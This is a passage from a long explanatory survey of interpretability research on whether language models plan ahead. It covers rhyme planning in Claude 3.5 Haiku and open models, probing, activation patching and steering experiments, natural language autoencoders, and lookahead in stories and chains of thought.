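Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, sometimes represents a rhyme word at the end of one line, before it writes the next, and that representation affects the words leading up to the rhyme. Most open models tested so far seem instead to use the last word of the previous line at the point where they produce the rhyme, even though a probe can often predict the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break.

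Couplets test planning over a longer distance than "an accountant" does. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. The first line also determines only the sound that the second must end with, so the model can still choose among several words.

### Three ways to reach "rabbit"

The best-known example is the prompt "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If each word is one token, "rabbit" is at k = 7 from the line break. A model could get there in at least three ways:

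- *Choosing the word early.* At the line break, the model already represents "rabbit". It writes "like a" because a comparison is a good way to bring in an animal.
- *Storing only the sound.* The vector at the line break records that the new line has to rhyme with "grab it". The model decides between "rabbit" and "habit" later.
- *Fetching the sound late.* The model writes "His hunger was like a starving" as it would in prose. Near the end of the line, it attends back to "grab it", retrieves the sound and looks for something starving that rhymes.

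Different experiments separate these accounts:

| Change to the hidden states | Word chosen early | Sound stored at the line break | Sound fetched late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | New last word, and perhaps no "like" | No effect | No effect |
| Replace the vector at the line break with one from a line that has another rhyme | New rhyme | New rhyme | No effect |
| Replace the vector at the last word of the first line, in an early layer | New rhyme | New rhyme | New rhyme |

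The last experiment can't distinguish between the accounts, because the rhyme sound has to come from the first line's last word whichever account is right. Much of the disagreement about open models comes from how researchers interpret results at that word's position.

### The word at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Haiku arrives at "rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the transcoders described earlier, with 30 million features, and worked back from the last word to the features that had raised its score. They expected to find improvisation, with sound and meaning coming together only at the end of the line. Instead, an important part of the circuit was at the line break:

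1. At "it", features for the ending sound become active.
2. At the line break, these activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the end of the second line, the candidates activate further features that make the model write "rabbit".

This circuit describes a simplified stand-in for Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" from another poem, changing one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break, so the added feature doesn't simply make "green" more likely wherever it is added.

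The "rabbit" features also affect the middle of the line. They activate features that usually come before comparisons, and these help produce "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model therefore plans both forward and backward, since the same features cause the later word and an earlier word that leads to it.

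In a broader test, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the second line ended in the added word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Haiku originally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "light", so the added word overrode the rhyme. The "green" line also differs from the original from its first word, which suggests that a word added at the line break can shape the whole line. Other results were more strained, such as a verse about "a bot named Claude" that continued "who tried to be helpful and green".

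The 70% measures how often Haiku follows a word that someone else has put at the line break, not how often Haiku puts one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some of the words or that the model may not always plan. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, which leaves open how common it is.

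### The last word or the line break?

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that needed fewer resources and would work on many models. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. As with "eye" and "heart", they steered each model by adding the difference between two average hidden states, here computed from 85 lines per family, at a single position in a new couplet. That position was either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

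In nearly all 23 models, the steered couplets ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary couplets ended in their own. The main exceptions were two small base models that rhyme badly even without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters.

That conclusion depends partly on defining forward planning as encoding properties of a later word at an earlier position. Under this definition, encoding the sound of "grab it" counts as planning because "rabbit" shares that sound. All the models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, typically in the lower layers, where the change comes close to replacing the word the model has just read. Any model that rhymes should respond to that, including one that retrieves the sound late. At the line break, only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly.

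Ma and Rui found almost the same division with activation patching. They used pairs of first lines that differ in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". The paired words are close in meaning, so the swap changes little besides the rhyme. While the model continued the "fright" line, they replaced its vector at one position with the vector from the "fear" line, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

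These are the shares of couplets that took the other rhyme when they replaced the vectors at a position in all layers at once:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector in just one layer was nearly as effective, peaking at 63% at layer 33. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the experiment used only five pairs of lines and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But the difference from the other models is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

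The experiment shows where the model gets the rhyme from, but not whether the rhyme affects how the second line begins, because the prompts already included that line's first words, such as "and hoped that".

### Decodable at the line break, but rarely used

The line break contains information about the rhyme even in models where patching it has no effect. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's last word from the vector at either the line break or the second line's first word. If rhyme information simply accumulated as the model read, probes at the later position should be about as accurate. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break were clearly more accurate. Their advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B in Gemma 3, but was indistinguishable from zero in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama models.

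A probe at the line break might predict the rhyme well even if the model has no plan. When the model processes the line break, it can attend to "fright" and copy some of that word's sound into the new vector. A probe trained on couplets can learn that "fright" often leads to "night". As Ma and Rui point out, the vector could contain this information without any later computation using it. In terms of the four claims at the start, the rhyme is decodable at the line break in all three families, but patching has shown it being used in only one model.

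Patching the line break could fail to detect that the model uses it, though, because the last word of the first line stays in place and later tokens can still attend to it. Maar and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in Gemma 3 27B when they blocked attention to the last word, the line break, or both. The model rhymed badly only when they blocked both, although its lines fitted the rhyme best when it could attend to both. So the near-zero results in Qwen and Llama show that these models follow the last word when the two positions indicate different rhymes. Testing whether the line break could supply the rhyme by itself would require replacing its vector while blocking attention to the last word.

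### The handoff in Gemma 3 27B

In Gemma 3 27B, the planning site moves from the last word to the line break partway up the network. Replacing the vector at the last word changes the rhyme when done in the early layers, but loses most of its effect around layer 30, where replacing the vector at the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Steering was consistent with this, as 85% to 95% of couplets took the new rhyme when they steered at the line break in layers 30 to 40.

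They then looked for the attention heads that carry the sound across. An attention head is one of several units in an attention module, each with its own pattern of weights over earlier positions. Changing single heads did nothing, so they ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. The top three give it at least 95% of their attention. To isolate this route, Ma and Rui worked in two stages:

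1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the vector at "fright" replaced by the one for "fear", and saved what the chosen heads then wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the original "fright" prompt again and inserted only those saved outputs at the line break.

When the top five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, were changed, 57% of couplets took the new rhyme. That is 90% of the 63% that did so when the whole vector was replaced. Changing randomly chosen heads or the feed-forward modules had no effect. The 90% figure is imprecise, again because it rests on only five pairs, and its interval extends beyond 100%.

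Nobody has explained why this model has a handoff and the others don't. Size can't be the whole reason, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and Gemma 2 9B much smaller. The way the models split text can't be the whole reason either. Gemma treats the line break as a separate token, while Qwen and Llama merge it with the comma before it, but the smaller Gemma 3 models split text the same way as this one and show no handoff.

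Maar and colleagues found a related difference between individual features in two models. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature that activates on words that rhyme with "night" also activates at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B activates on the words themselves but not specifically at the line break after them.

### A word or only a sound?

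"Fright" and "fear" don't rhyme, so Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed with "fear" as a success. The Gemma handoff may therefore carry the rhyme sound without specifying the word. Testing for a particular word would require two candidates that rhyme with each other.

Maar and colleagues also tried steering between two words that rhyme with each other, "light" and "night". They collected first lines that led the model to one of the two words at least 80% of the time, computed a steering vector at the line break, and applied it after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". The vector changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering between rhyme families had a stronger effect in both models.

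Even the 50 points don't prove that Gemma 3 27B had chosen a word. Lines that lead to "night" are probably darker in mood than lines that lead to "light", and only a handful of lines passed the 80% filter. The vector may have carried that mood, which then led the model to the word later. Haiku is still the better example of early word choice, because it had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit", and suppressing one led it to the other.

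In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit that fits late fetching. Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model begins the second line with little sign of planning. About halfway through, features for the approaching end of a line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The model then retrieves one feature for the vowel in "stayed" and another for its final consonant, and these stay active until they help produce "laid". If the carrot couplet worked the same way, the model wrote "His hunger was" without regard to the rhyme and retrieved the sound of "grab it" somewhere around "like a starving".

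### Do the earlier words suit the rhyme?

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the model only the second line of a couplet, without its last word, and let the model complete it with no indication that it came from a couplet. If "And stood for years, enduring every" still leads to "trick", the words alone favour the rhyme with "brick" in the missing first line. In all 23 models, the completions matched the original rhyme family more often than chance. After steering, they matched the new family about as often.

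Hanna and Ameisen came to a different conclusion about Qwen-3. They reduced the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for a new one. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of couplets then took the new rhyme; the 14B model ordinarily rhymes about 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they didn't suit the new rhyme any better. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and kept steering, the models produced the new rhyme equally often after the original line and after the line written under steering.

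When the steering stopped and the first line stayed visible, the steered lines returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. That comparison is unfair because the experiment included only couplets that originally rhymed.

Some of the Qwen-3 models appear in both studies, so size and training can't explain the disagreement. But the tests differ, and Hanna and Ameisen's is harder to pass. Maar and colleagues tested whether the words alone make a rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line makes the rhyme more likely than an unsteered one does when the model is already being pushed towards it.

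The steering vectors also differ. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that represent sounds, and by their own account their selection rule missed many of these. Maar and colleagues' vectors are averages over whole lines, so they include everything that distinguishes one rhyme family from another. Lines that end in "night" or "light" may tend to be about darkness and brightness, and a second line on the same subject could easily end in "light" even if the sound had no effect on the words before it. Maar and colleagues balanced the words within each family, which reduced this risk but couldn't remove it. Running their test on lines steered with the Qwen-3 sound features would show which difference matters more.

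The hidden-line test also doesn't show how early the planning starts. A line that ends "in the dead of" will lead to "night" even if the model first represented "night" only four words before the end. And with the first line hidden, "His hunger was like a starving" might well lead to "wolf", even though Haiku had represented "rabbit" from the beginning.

More detailed evidence from open models suggests that they plan a few words ahead. Maar and colleagues examined four couplets by Gemma 2 9B at the points where steering changed the wording. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally preferred "every trick", but when steered towards words like "rain" it preferred "sun and rain". Changing the outputs of two attention heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect. These heads attend to the last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they substantially affect the wording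 only at certain points, usually near the line's end. So even a model with a planning site at the line break may not use the information stored there until fairly late in the second line.

Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in a small minority of Qwen-3 14B's couplets. A feature for "night", for example, became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they amplified such features in children's stories, the models sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream", and larger models did so more often. But few outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and also adapted the preceding words to fit it.

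The evidence about "like" in Haiku also covers a short distance, since "like" comes only three words before "rabbit". Haiku differs in that the influence starts from the line break and comes from a particular word. The rewritten lines about the silver moon go further, but the researchers supplied the word in that case.

### Rhymes and answers

In the question-answering test by Maar and colleagues, the last word of the question was likewise usually the best place to steer. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward another produced that noun much less often than a question about it would have. Maar and colleagues infer that the model spreads information about the answer over several positions. The two heads that carry rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to these answers, and a head in a much later layer matters more, so the model doesn't seem to use a single mechanism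 for all planning.

Across all prompts in the lost-keys test, steering Gemma 3 27B from "3" towards "1" produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. In the opposite direction, steering changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to "3". So the vectors probably contain information about the verb itself, which is the same weakness as with "a" and "an".

### Turning the line break into text

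A newer method describes a hidden state in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser V, receives a hidden state h and writes a description of a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training reduces the average error

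L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. If h̄ is the average hidden state, the share of variation that survives the round trip is

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

This measure is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average vector and 1 if it makes no errors. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

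This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. That model had been asked which features of a text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser was therefore trained to describe likely continuations before it learned to reconstruct anything. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

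They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model than Haiku, using the same carrot couplet. At the line break, the description mentioned a verse that would probably end with a rabbit, and also suggested "habit". By itself, this is weak evidence of a plan, because a verbaliser that finds "carrot" and "grab it" in the vector could add "rabbit" on its own, much as other decoders have added their own knowledge. The couplet had also been online since March 2025, so it may have been in Opus 4.6's training data.

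To test whether the model uses what the description mentions, they edited the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference Δ at the line break only:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength of the edit is set by α. From α = 0.5 upward, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. One line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Overall, the edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

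The experiment shows that a change at the line break can alter the last word of the next line in Opus 4.6, but it is less clear that the change altered an existing plan. The edited description contained the word "mouse", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the vector may just have made "mouse" more likely in general. Replacing the whole vector with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planned words. This result supports the earlier finding about Haiku with a different method and suggests that the Opus experiment may have targeted the wrong layer.

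The descriptions also contain false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. The description for the carrot couplet gave "rabbit" as the last token before the line break, but the line ended in "grab it". It also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. On ordinary text, the researchers found that claims about the general subject were true more often than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average. Confabulation didn't become noticeably rarer during training.

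All these checks test statements about text the model has already read, which anyone can compare with the prompt. A statement about what the model will write is harder to check, because a plan can be real even if the model later abandons it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends looking for themes instead of relying on single claims, and confirming findings with other methods. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect hidden states directly, because newer models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

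## How far ahead does the information reach?

Probes can predict general properties of a text, such as its subject or the kind of event coming up in a story, sentences or paragraphs before the model writes the relevant words. Individual tokens are much harder to predict. On ordinary text, linear probes do no better than token frequencies by k = 8, and even a planned rhyme is only a line ahead. Some of the success with general properties comes from the text itself, since anyone who has read the start of a story can guess roughly what will follow. In one study that compared hidden states with predictors that use only the text, the hidden states were clearly better at predicting the next event in a story, but not reliably better for later events.

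### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict properties of a response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In one task, the model reads the first sentence of a children's story and adds one sentence that introduces a new animal. The probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, predicts which of four animals it will be. There were six tasks in all:

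| Task for the model | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Answer a general question | Number of tokens in the response, up to 1,000 |
| Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to eight |
| Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals |
| Explain briefly, then choose an answer | Which of five options |
| Analyse a hard question, then choose an answer | Whether the answer will be correct |
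| Discuss a statement, then take a position | Whether the position will match the facts |

Dong and colleagues call the fifth property "answer confidence", although the probe predicts whether the answer is correct. They tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them instruction-tuned, with greedy decoding. The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks. The probes' estimates of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true figures in the tuned models and more weakly in the others. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less well.

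Random guessing is a weak baseline, because the prompt alone may reveal the property. Dong and colleagues address a related problem they call first-token shortcuts. If a model answers some questions in French and others in English, a probe that detects the language of the first token can tell "oui" from "yes" without any information about the decision. The researchers therefore had the models explain before choosing, so that the first token wouldn't reveal the choice.

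The question itself can still reveal the answer. One example from Dong and colleagues is a question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, with "populated areas" among the options. Any predictor that can answer this question can also predict a competent model's choice. Similarly, an exam question may look hard, and a request for an overview will probably get a longer answer than a request for a date. A predictor given only the prompt's text would show how much the hidden state adds, but Dong and colleagues didn't train one.

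The distances are also shorter than "the whole response" suggests. The animal appears within a single sentence. Dong and colleagues also created additional examples by truncating some responses several tokens before the animal or the chosen option and using the hidden states at the cutoff. They kept the original and truncated versions of a response in the same split, so the test sets presumably contain both.

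These extra examples may also explain why the probes' accuracy, measured at regular intervals through a response, was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The probes were trained on hidden states from the end of the prompt and shortly before the key word, so they may have done worse in the middle because they had few training examples from there. The researchers suggest instead that the model starts with an overview, then concentrates on the next few words, and finally returns to the larger plan.

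### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task to test whether the hidden state at the end of the prompt affects which animal the model writes. They started with 1,000 story openings and kept those that led to one of the four most common animals, which usually left 600 or more. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. F1 is an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. Two of the Qwen-3 models came close to 0.6, and the rest stayed below 0.5.

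They then paired each prompt with a random one that had led to a different animal, for example a fox prompt with an owl prompt. They replaced the hidden states at the last position of the fox prompt, in every layer, with those from the owl prompt, and let the model write. If those hidden states determine the animal, the model should now write "owl". The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%.

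Their second argument is that the words before the animal don't prepare for that animal in particular. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but many animals are small and curious. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the task probably involves neither forward nor backward planning, even though the probes succeed.

Dong and colleagues could reply that a failed patch doesn't refute their weaker claim. They define planning as encoding a long-term property that doesn't follow from the next token, and they leave it to future research whether the model uses this information.

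The test itself may also have a weakness. The patch changed only one position, so the model could still attend to the unchanged opening of the fox story at earlier positions. Similarly, Gemma 3 27B could take a rhyme from either of two positions. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that an experimenter might have to change several features to get a strong effect, and that patching worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the other models. Blocking attention to the story's opening while patching the last position would show whether that position can determine the animal by itself.

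However, if the model normally draws directly on the opening when it chooses an animal, the information at the end of the prompt may be only a by-product of processing the prompt. A story set by a pond makes a frog more likely, so a probe that detects the pond will often predict the frog correctly. Neither study tested how well the opening sentence alone predicts the animal. The experiments therefore show that the animal can be decoded, but not how much better the hidden state predicts it than the text alone does. They also provide little evidence that the model uses this particular hidden state to choose the animal.

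### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover an entire paragraph from the blank line before it. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to a million texts, about ten million paragraphs in all, and saved the hidden states from all layers at the paragraph breaks. They decoded these in two ways:

- *Transplanting.* They put the hidden states into a run of the same model whose prompt contained only a paragraph break, and let it write up to 128 tokens. This is close to the fixed-prompt decoder in *Future Lens*, but it transplants every layer at once and doesn't supply any of the true tokens.
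- *Mapping.* They trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents the meaning of the coming paragraph. A separate, existing decoder then turned the vector into text.

To score the results, they used another model to convert each text into a vector and measured how closely the decoded paragraph's vector matched that of the real one, with 1 for a perfect match:

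| Source of the paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Model given only a paragraph break | 0.20 |
| Transplanted hidden states | 0.43 |
| Model given the real paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Model given all the earlier text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break are therefore about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens, though they don't necessarily contain those tokens. The opening of a paragraph often names its subject, and the decoders mostly recovered the subject. A language model judge found that 76% of the linear map's paragraphs were at least in a related field, such as archaeology for history, compared with 4% of those generated from only a paragraph break. But only 3% shared details with supporting facts. Transplanting got the subject right less often (43%) and the details more often (15%).

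The last row of the table gives a kind of text-only comparison. The same model, given all the earlier text, did far better than either decoder. Much of what determines the next paragraph is therefore spread over the earlier positions, or becomes available only when the model runs again.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the line break after the prompt. The outlines matched the text's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the text. The prompts specified a title and a list of topics, so the subject could be decoded even if the model had not planned the text.

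In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B wrote one paragraph on a topic such as blockchain and the next on something unrelated, such as Mayan architecture. Pochinkov and colleagues transplanted the hidden states at each token around the break. Across 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They infer that the model prepares a paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph.

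The method makes this result more likely. A hidden state from the middle of a sentence about blockchain will make the model finish that sentence, even if the state also contains information about architecture. The low figure before the break therefore shows that the next topic doesn't yet dominate what the model writes, and a probe trained to find that topic might do better.

### Events in a story

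In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the text-only comparison that the earlier studies lack. They gave four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model picked out 23,355 main events, about 12 per story, and marked whether each one changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world, with more than one label allowed. Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 92% of them.

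Jung and colleagues used linear probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. They measured the results by average precision. For the label "between characters", this means ranking all the positions by the probe's score and checking how many of the highest-ranked ones precede an event with that label. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a constant guess scores the share of events that have the label.

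They compared the probes with two text-only predictors that used the same stories and the same kind of linear classifier. One received a single vector from a text-embedding model for the entire story so far, and the other received the average of separate vectors for its parts. The table gives the probes' advantage in average precision over a constant guess and over the better of the two text predictors:

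| Model | Over a constant guess, 1 / 2 / 4 events ahead | Over text, 1 / 2 / 4 events ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .229 / .141 / .094 | .090 / .027 / .026 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | .213 / .158 / .102 | .041 / .016 / −.017 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .282 / .215 / .160 | .081 / .012 / −.022 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | .190 / .112 / .075 | .081 / .008 / −.019 |

Adjacent events were 344 characters apart on average, or roughly 60 words, so four events ahead is roughly 240 words. All the gains over a constant guess in the table were statistically significant, but the advantage over both text predictors was significant only for the next event. Further ahead, the text predictors did about as well and sometimes better.

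Jung and colleagues trained a predictor on just two numbers, how many sentences and how many tokens the model had written so far. For the next event, its gain over a constant guess was between a quarter and two-fifths of the gain from using the hidden states. Stories tend to develop in similar ways, so the position in a story helps predict what kind of event comes next.

The advantage at the next event is better evidence that hidden states contain extra information, but the advantage depends on the text predictors used for comparison. A text-embedding model isn't trained to continue stories, whereas the hidden states come from the model that wrote them. Jung and colleagues accept that a stronger text predictor might close the gap. The story so far may contain the same information in a form that their linear classifiers couldn't use.

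They also tested whether the probe's direction can influence a story. They added the direction that predicts an event between characters to OLMo's hidden states, or subtracted it from them, at the end of the prompt and at every token the model wrote. At 16 times the direction's normal variation, adding it raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At 32 times, the changes were +26 and −33 points. A random direction of the same size lowered the share by 7 to 8 points at these strengths, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the effect.

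The strongest steering also damaged some stories. Of the 100 stories with the direction added at 32 times, 8 had disruptive repetition and 7 contained no events. Steering failed in Gemma, where probes predicted this label best. Weak steering had no clear effect, and strong steering in either direction made every story degenerate.

The OLMo result shows that the direction can change what kind of story the model writes. It doesn't show that the hidden state at the end of one event determines the next event, because the intervention continued throughout the story. The intervention may just have made words about relationships more likely at each step, which is an effect at k = 1.

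### A chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. If the model had already settled the answer at the start, the written reasoning would be unnecessary. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on 12 tasks with two models. One was Qwen3-32B, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Their decoder, Tele-Lens, converts a hidden state h into a vector that the model's own output matrix L can read:

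ĥₖ = GELU((h + eₖ)A)B, p̂ₖ = softmax(ĥₖL)

The matrix A reduces the hidden state to 256 numbers, the GELU function makes the decoder nonlinear, and B restores the original size. The learned vector eₖ specifies how far ahead the decoder predicts. To predict the final answer, Xu and colleagues leave out eₖ and train the decoder on the answer instead of a later token.

In the parity task, the model counts through a list to find out whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times. The whole list is in the prompt, so the answer is fixed from the start. Yet in the 7B model, the decoder gave the right answer a probability of only 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, which is no better than chance, and 0.97 after the last digit. In Qwen3-32B, the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.94.

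Xu and colleagues conclude that models look only a short way ahead. The parity result shows that neither model computed the answer in advance in a form the decoder could read. But it provides little evidence about whether the models had partly prepared the answer. Even if a model had correctly counted every digit but one, a probe for the final parity would still perform at chance, because the parity would depend on the remaining digit.

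On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the decoder did better than chance within the first few tokens of the reasoning. However, on almost all tasks this early guess was less accurate than the model's answer when it had to respond without reasoning. The guess therefore looks more like a first impression than the result of reasoning the model has already completed internally.

Early predictions can still be useful. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the decoder was confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the parity problems, and average accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

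They also tried to predict the length of the reasoning from its first tokens. This worked well for parity, where a longer list needs more counting. It worked poorly when the model had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, because the length depends on the route between them and can't be determined from the size of the input. The size of the input could also explain some of Dong and colleagues' success at predicting response length.

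For individual tokens, the results were similar to those on ordinary text. In the 7B model, the decoder's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time at the next two positions, and accuracy generally fell with distance, up to eight positions ahead. The decoder stayed accurate further ahead only in tasks with a fixed pattern of reasoning, such as counting through a list.

### Measuring shared information without a probe

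All these probes predict a property that the researcher has chosen, and they can learn regularities of their own. *Internal Planning in Language Models* instead measures how much the model's hidden states over the prompt have in common with the states from which it later writes. Hidden states contain too many numbers to do this directly, so the method first compresses them:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, turns all the hidden states over the prompt, except those of the last layer, into one code A from a fixed list.
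2. A second autoencoder turns the last-layer state at a later position into a code B.
3. Over many texts, one counts how often each pair of codes occurs together and computes the mutual information.

The formula is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the codes are independent, and it rises the more one code reveals about the other. The result depends on how the autoencoders compress the states and on how many codes are available. The paper therefore only compares values within one experiment and doesn't treat them as a score for planning.

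The experiments used small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In another task, the prompt listed the connections in a network and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On six-point paths, the shared information stayed comparatively high throughout. On four-point paths, it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first. This could mean that the model worked backwards from the goal, but the paper also suggests a simpler reason, that there may be less uncertainty about the last step.

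High mutual information doesn't prove that the model found the path in advance. The prompt contains every connection, so a code that only summarises the network will share information with any later step that depends on the network.

A second experiment partly deals with this. Each network had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with them. When the model wrote one correct path, the code for the prompt also contained information about the other. With ordinary next-token training, it contained 7.60 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy in the short task, and 1.45 times as much in the long one. A plain record of the connections shouldn't favour a correct path over the decoy, so the models had apparently begun to separate correct paths from incorrect ones before writing. The experiment doesn't show whether they used the path they didn't write.

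### Why general properties last longer, and why there is no single horizon

To predict an exact token, a decoder has to get both the word and its position right. Suppose each of the next 100 words has an independent 2% chance of being "fox". A guess that the fiftieth word will be "fox" is right 2% of the time, but a guess that "fox" will appear somewhere in the 100 words is right 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Many continuations also share a subject or a type of event. If the model writes "a curious fox" instead of "a small, curious fox", the animal is the same, but every later token comes two positions earlier because "small" and the comma are missing.

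General properties of a text also tend to change slowly. A text about archaeology is usually still about archaeology a hundred words later, and its subject helps predict almost every word in between. A model may therefore represent the subject at each position only because it helps predict the next token, as in the breadcrumbs account, so being able to decode information about distant tokens is not evidence of pre-caching.

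A distant property can be decoded if it persists through the text or follows easily from what the model has read. A simple property may do neither. Parity, for example, is a single yes-or-no fact, but it couldn't be decoded until the last digit.

The horizon therefore depends on the property, the kind of text, and the baseline used for comparison. With the same hidden states, Jung and colleagues' probes on Gemma beat a constant guess up to nine events ahead, but beat both the constant guess and the text predictors only one event ahead. The nine-event limit does not show that the information ends there, because fewer stories are long enough to test each greater distance. At 17 events ahead, only five of Gemma's 100 test stories remained.

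## Does training on several tokens at once change what can be decoded?

In the small models that researchers have compared, training to predict several tokens at once usually makes later tokens easier to decode from the late hidden states. The models' next-token predictions often get slightly worse, and their output improves on some tasks but not on others.

### One vector, several targets

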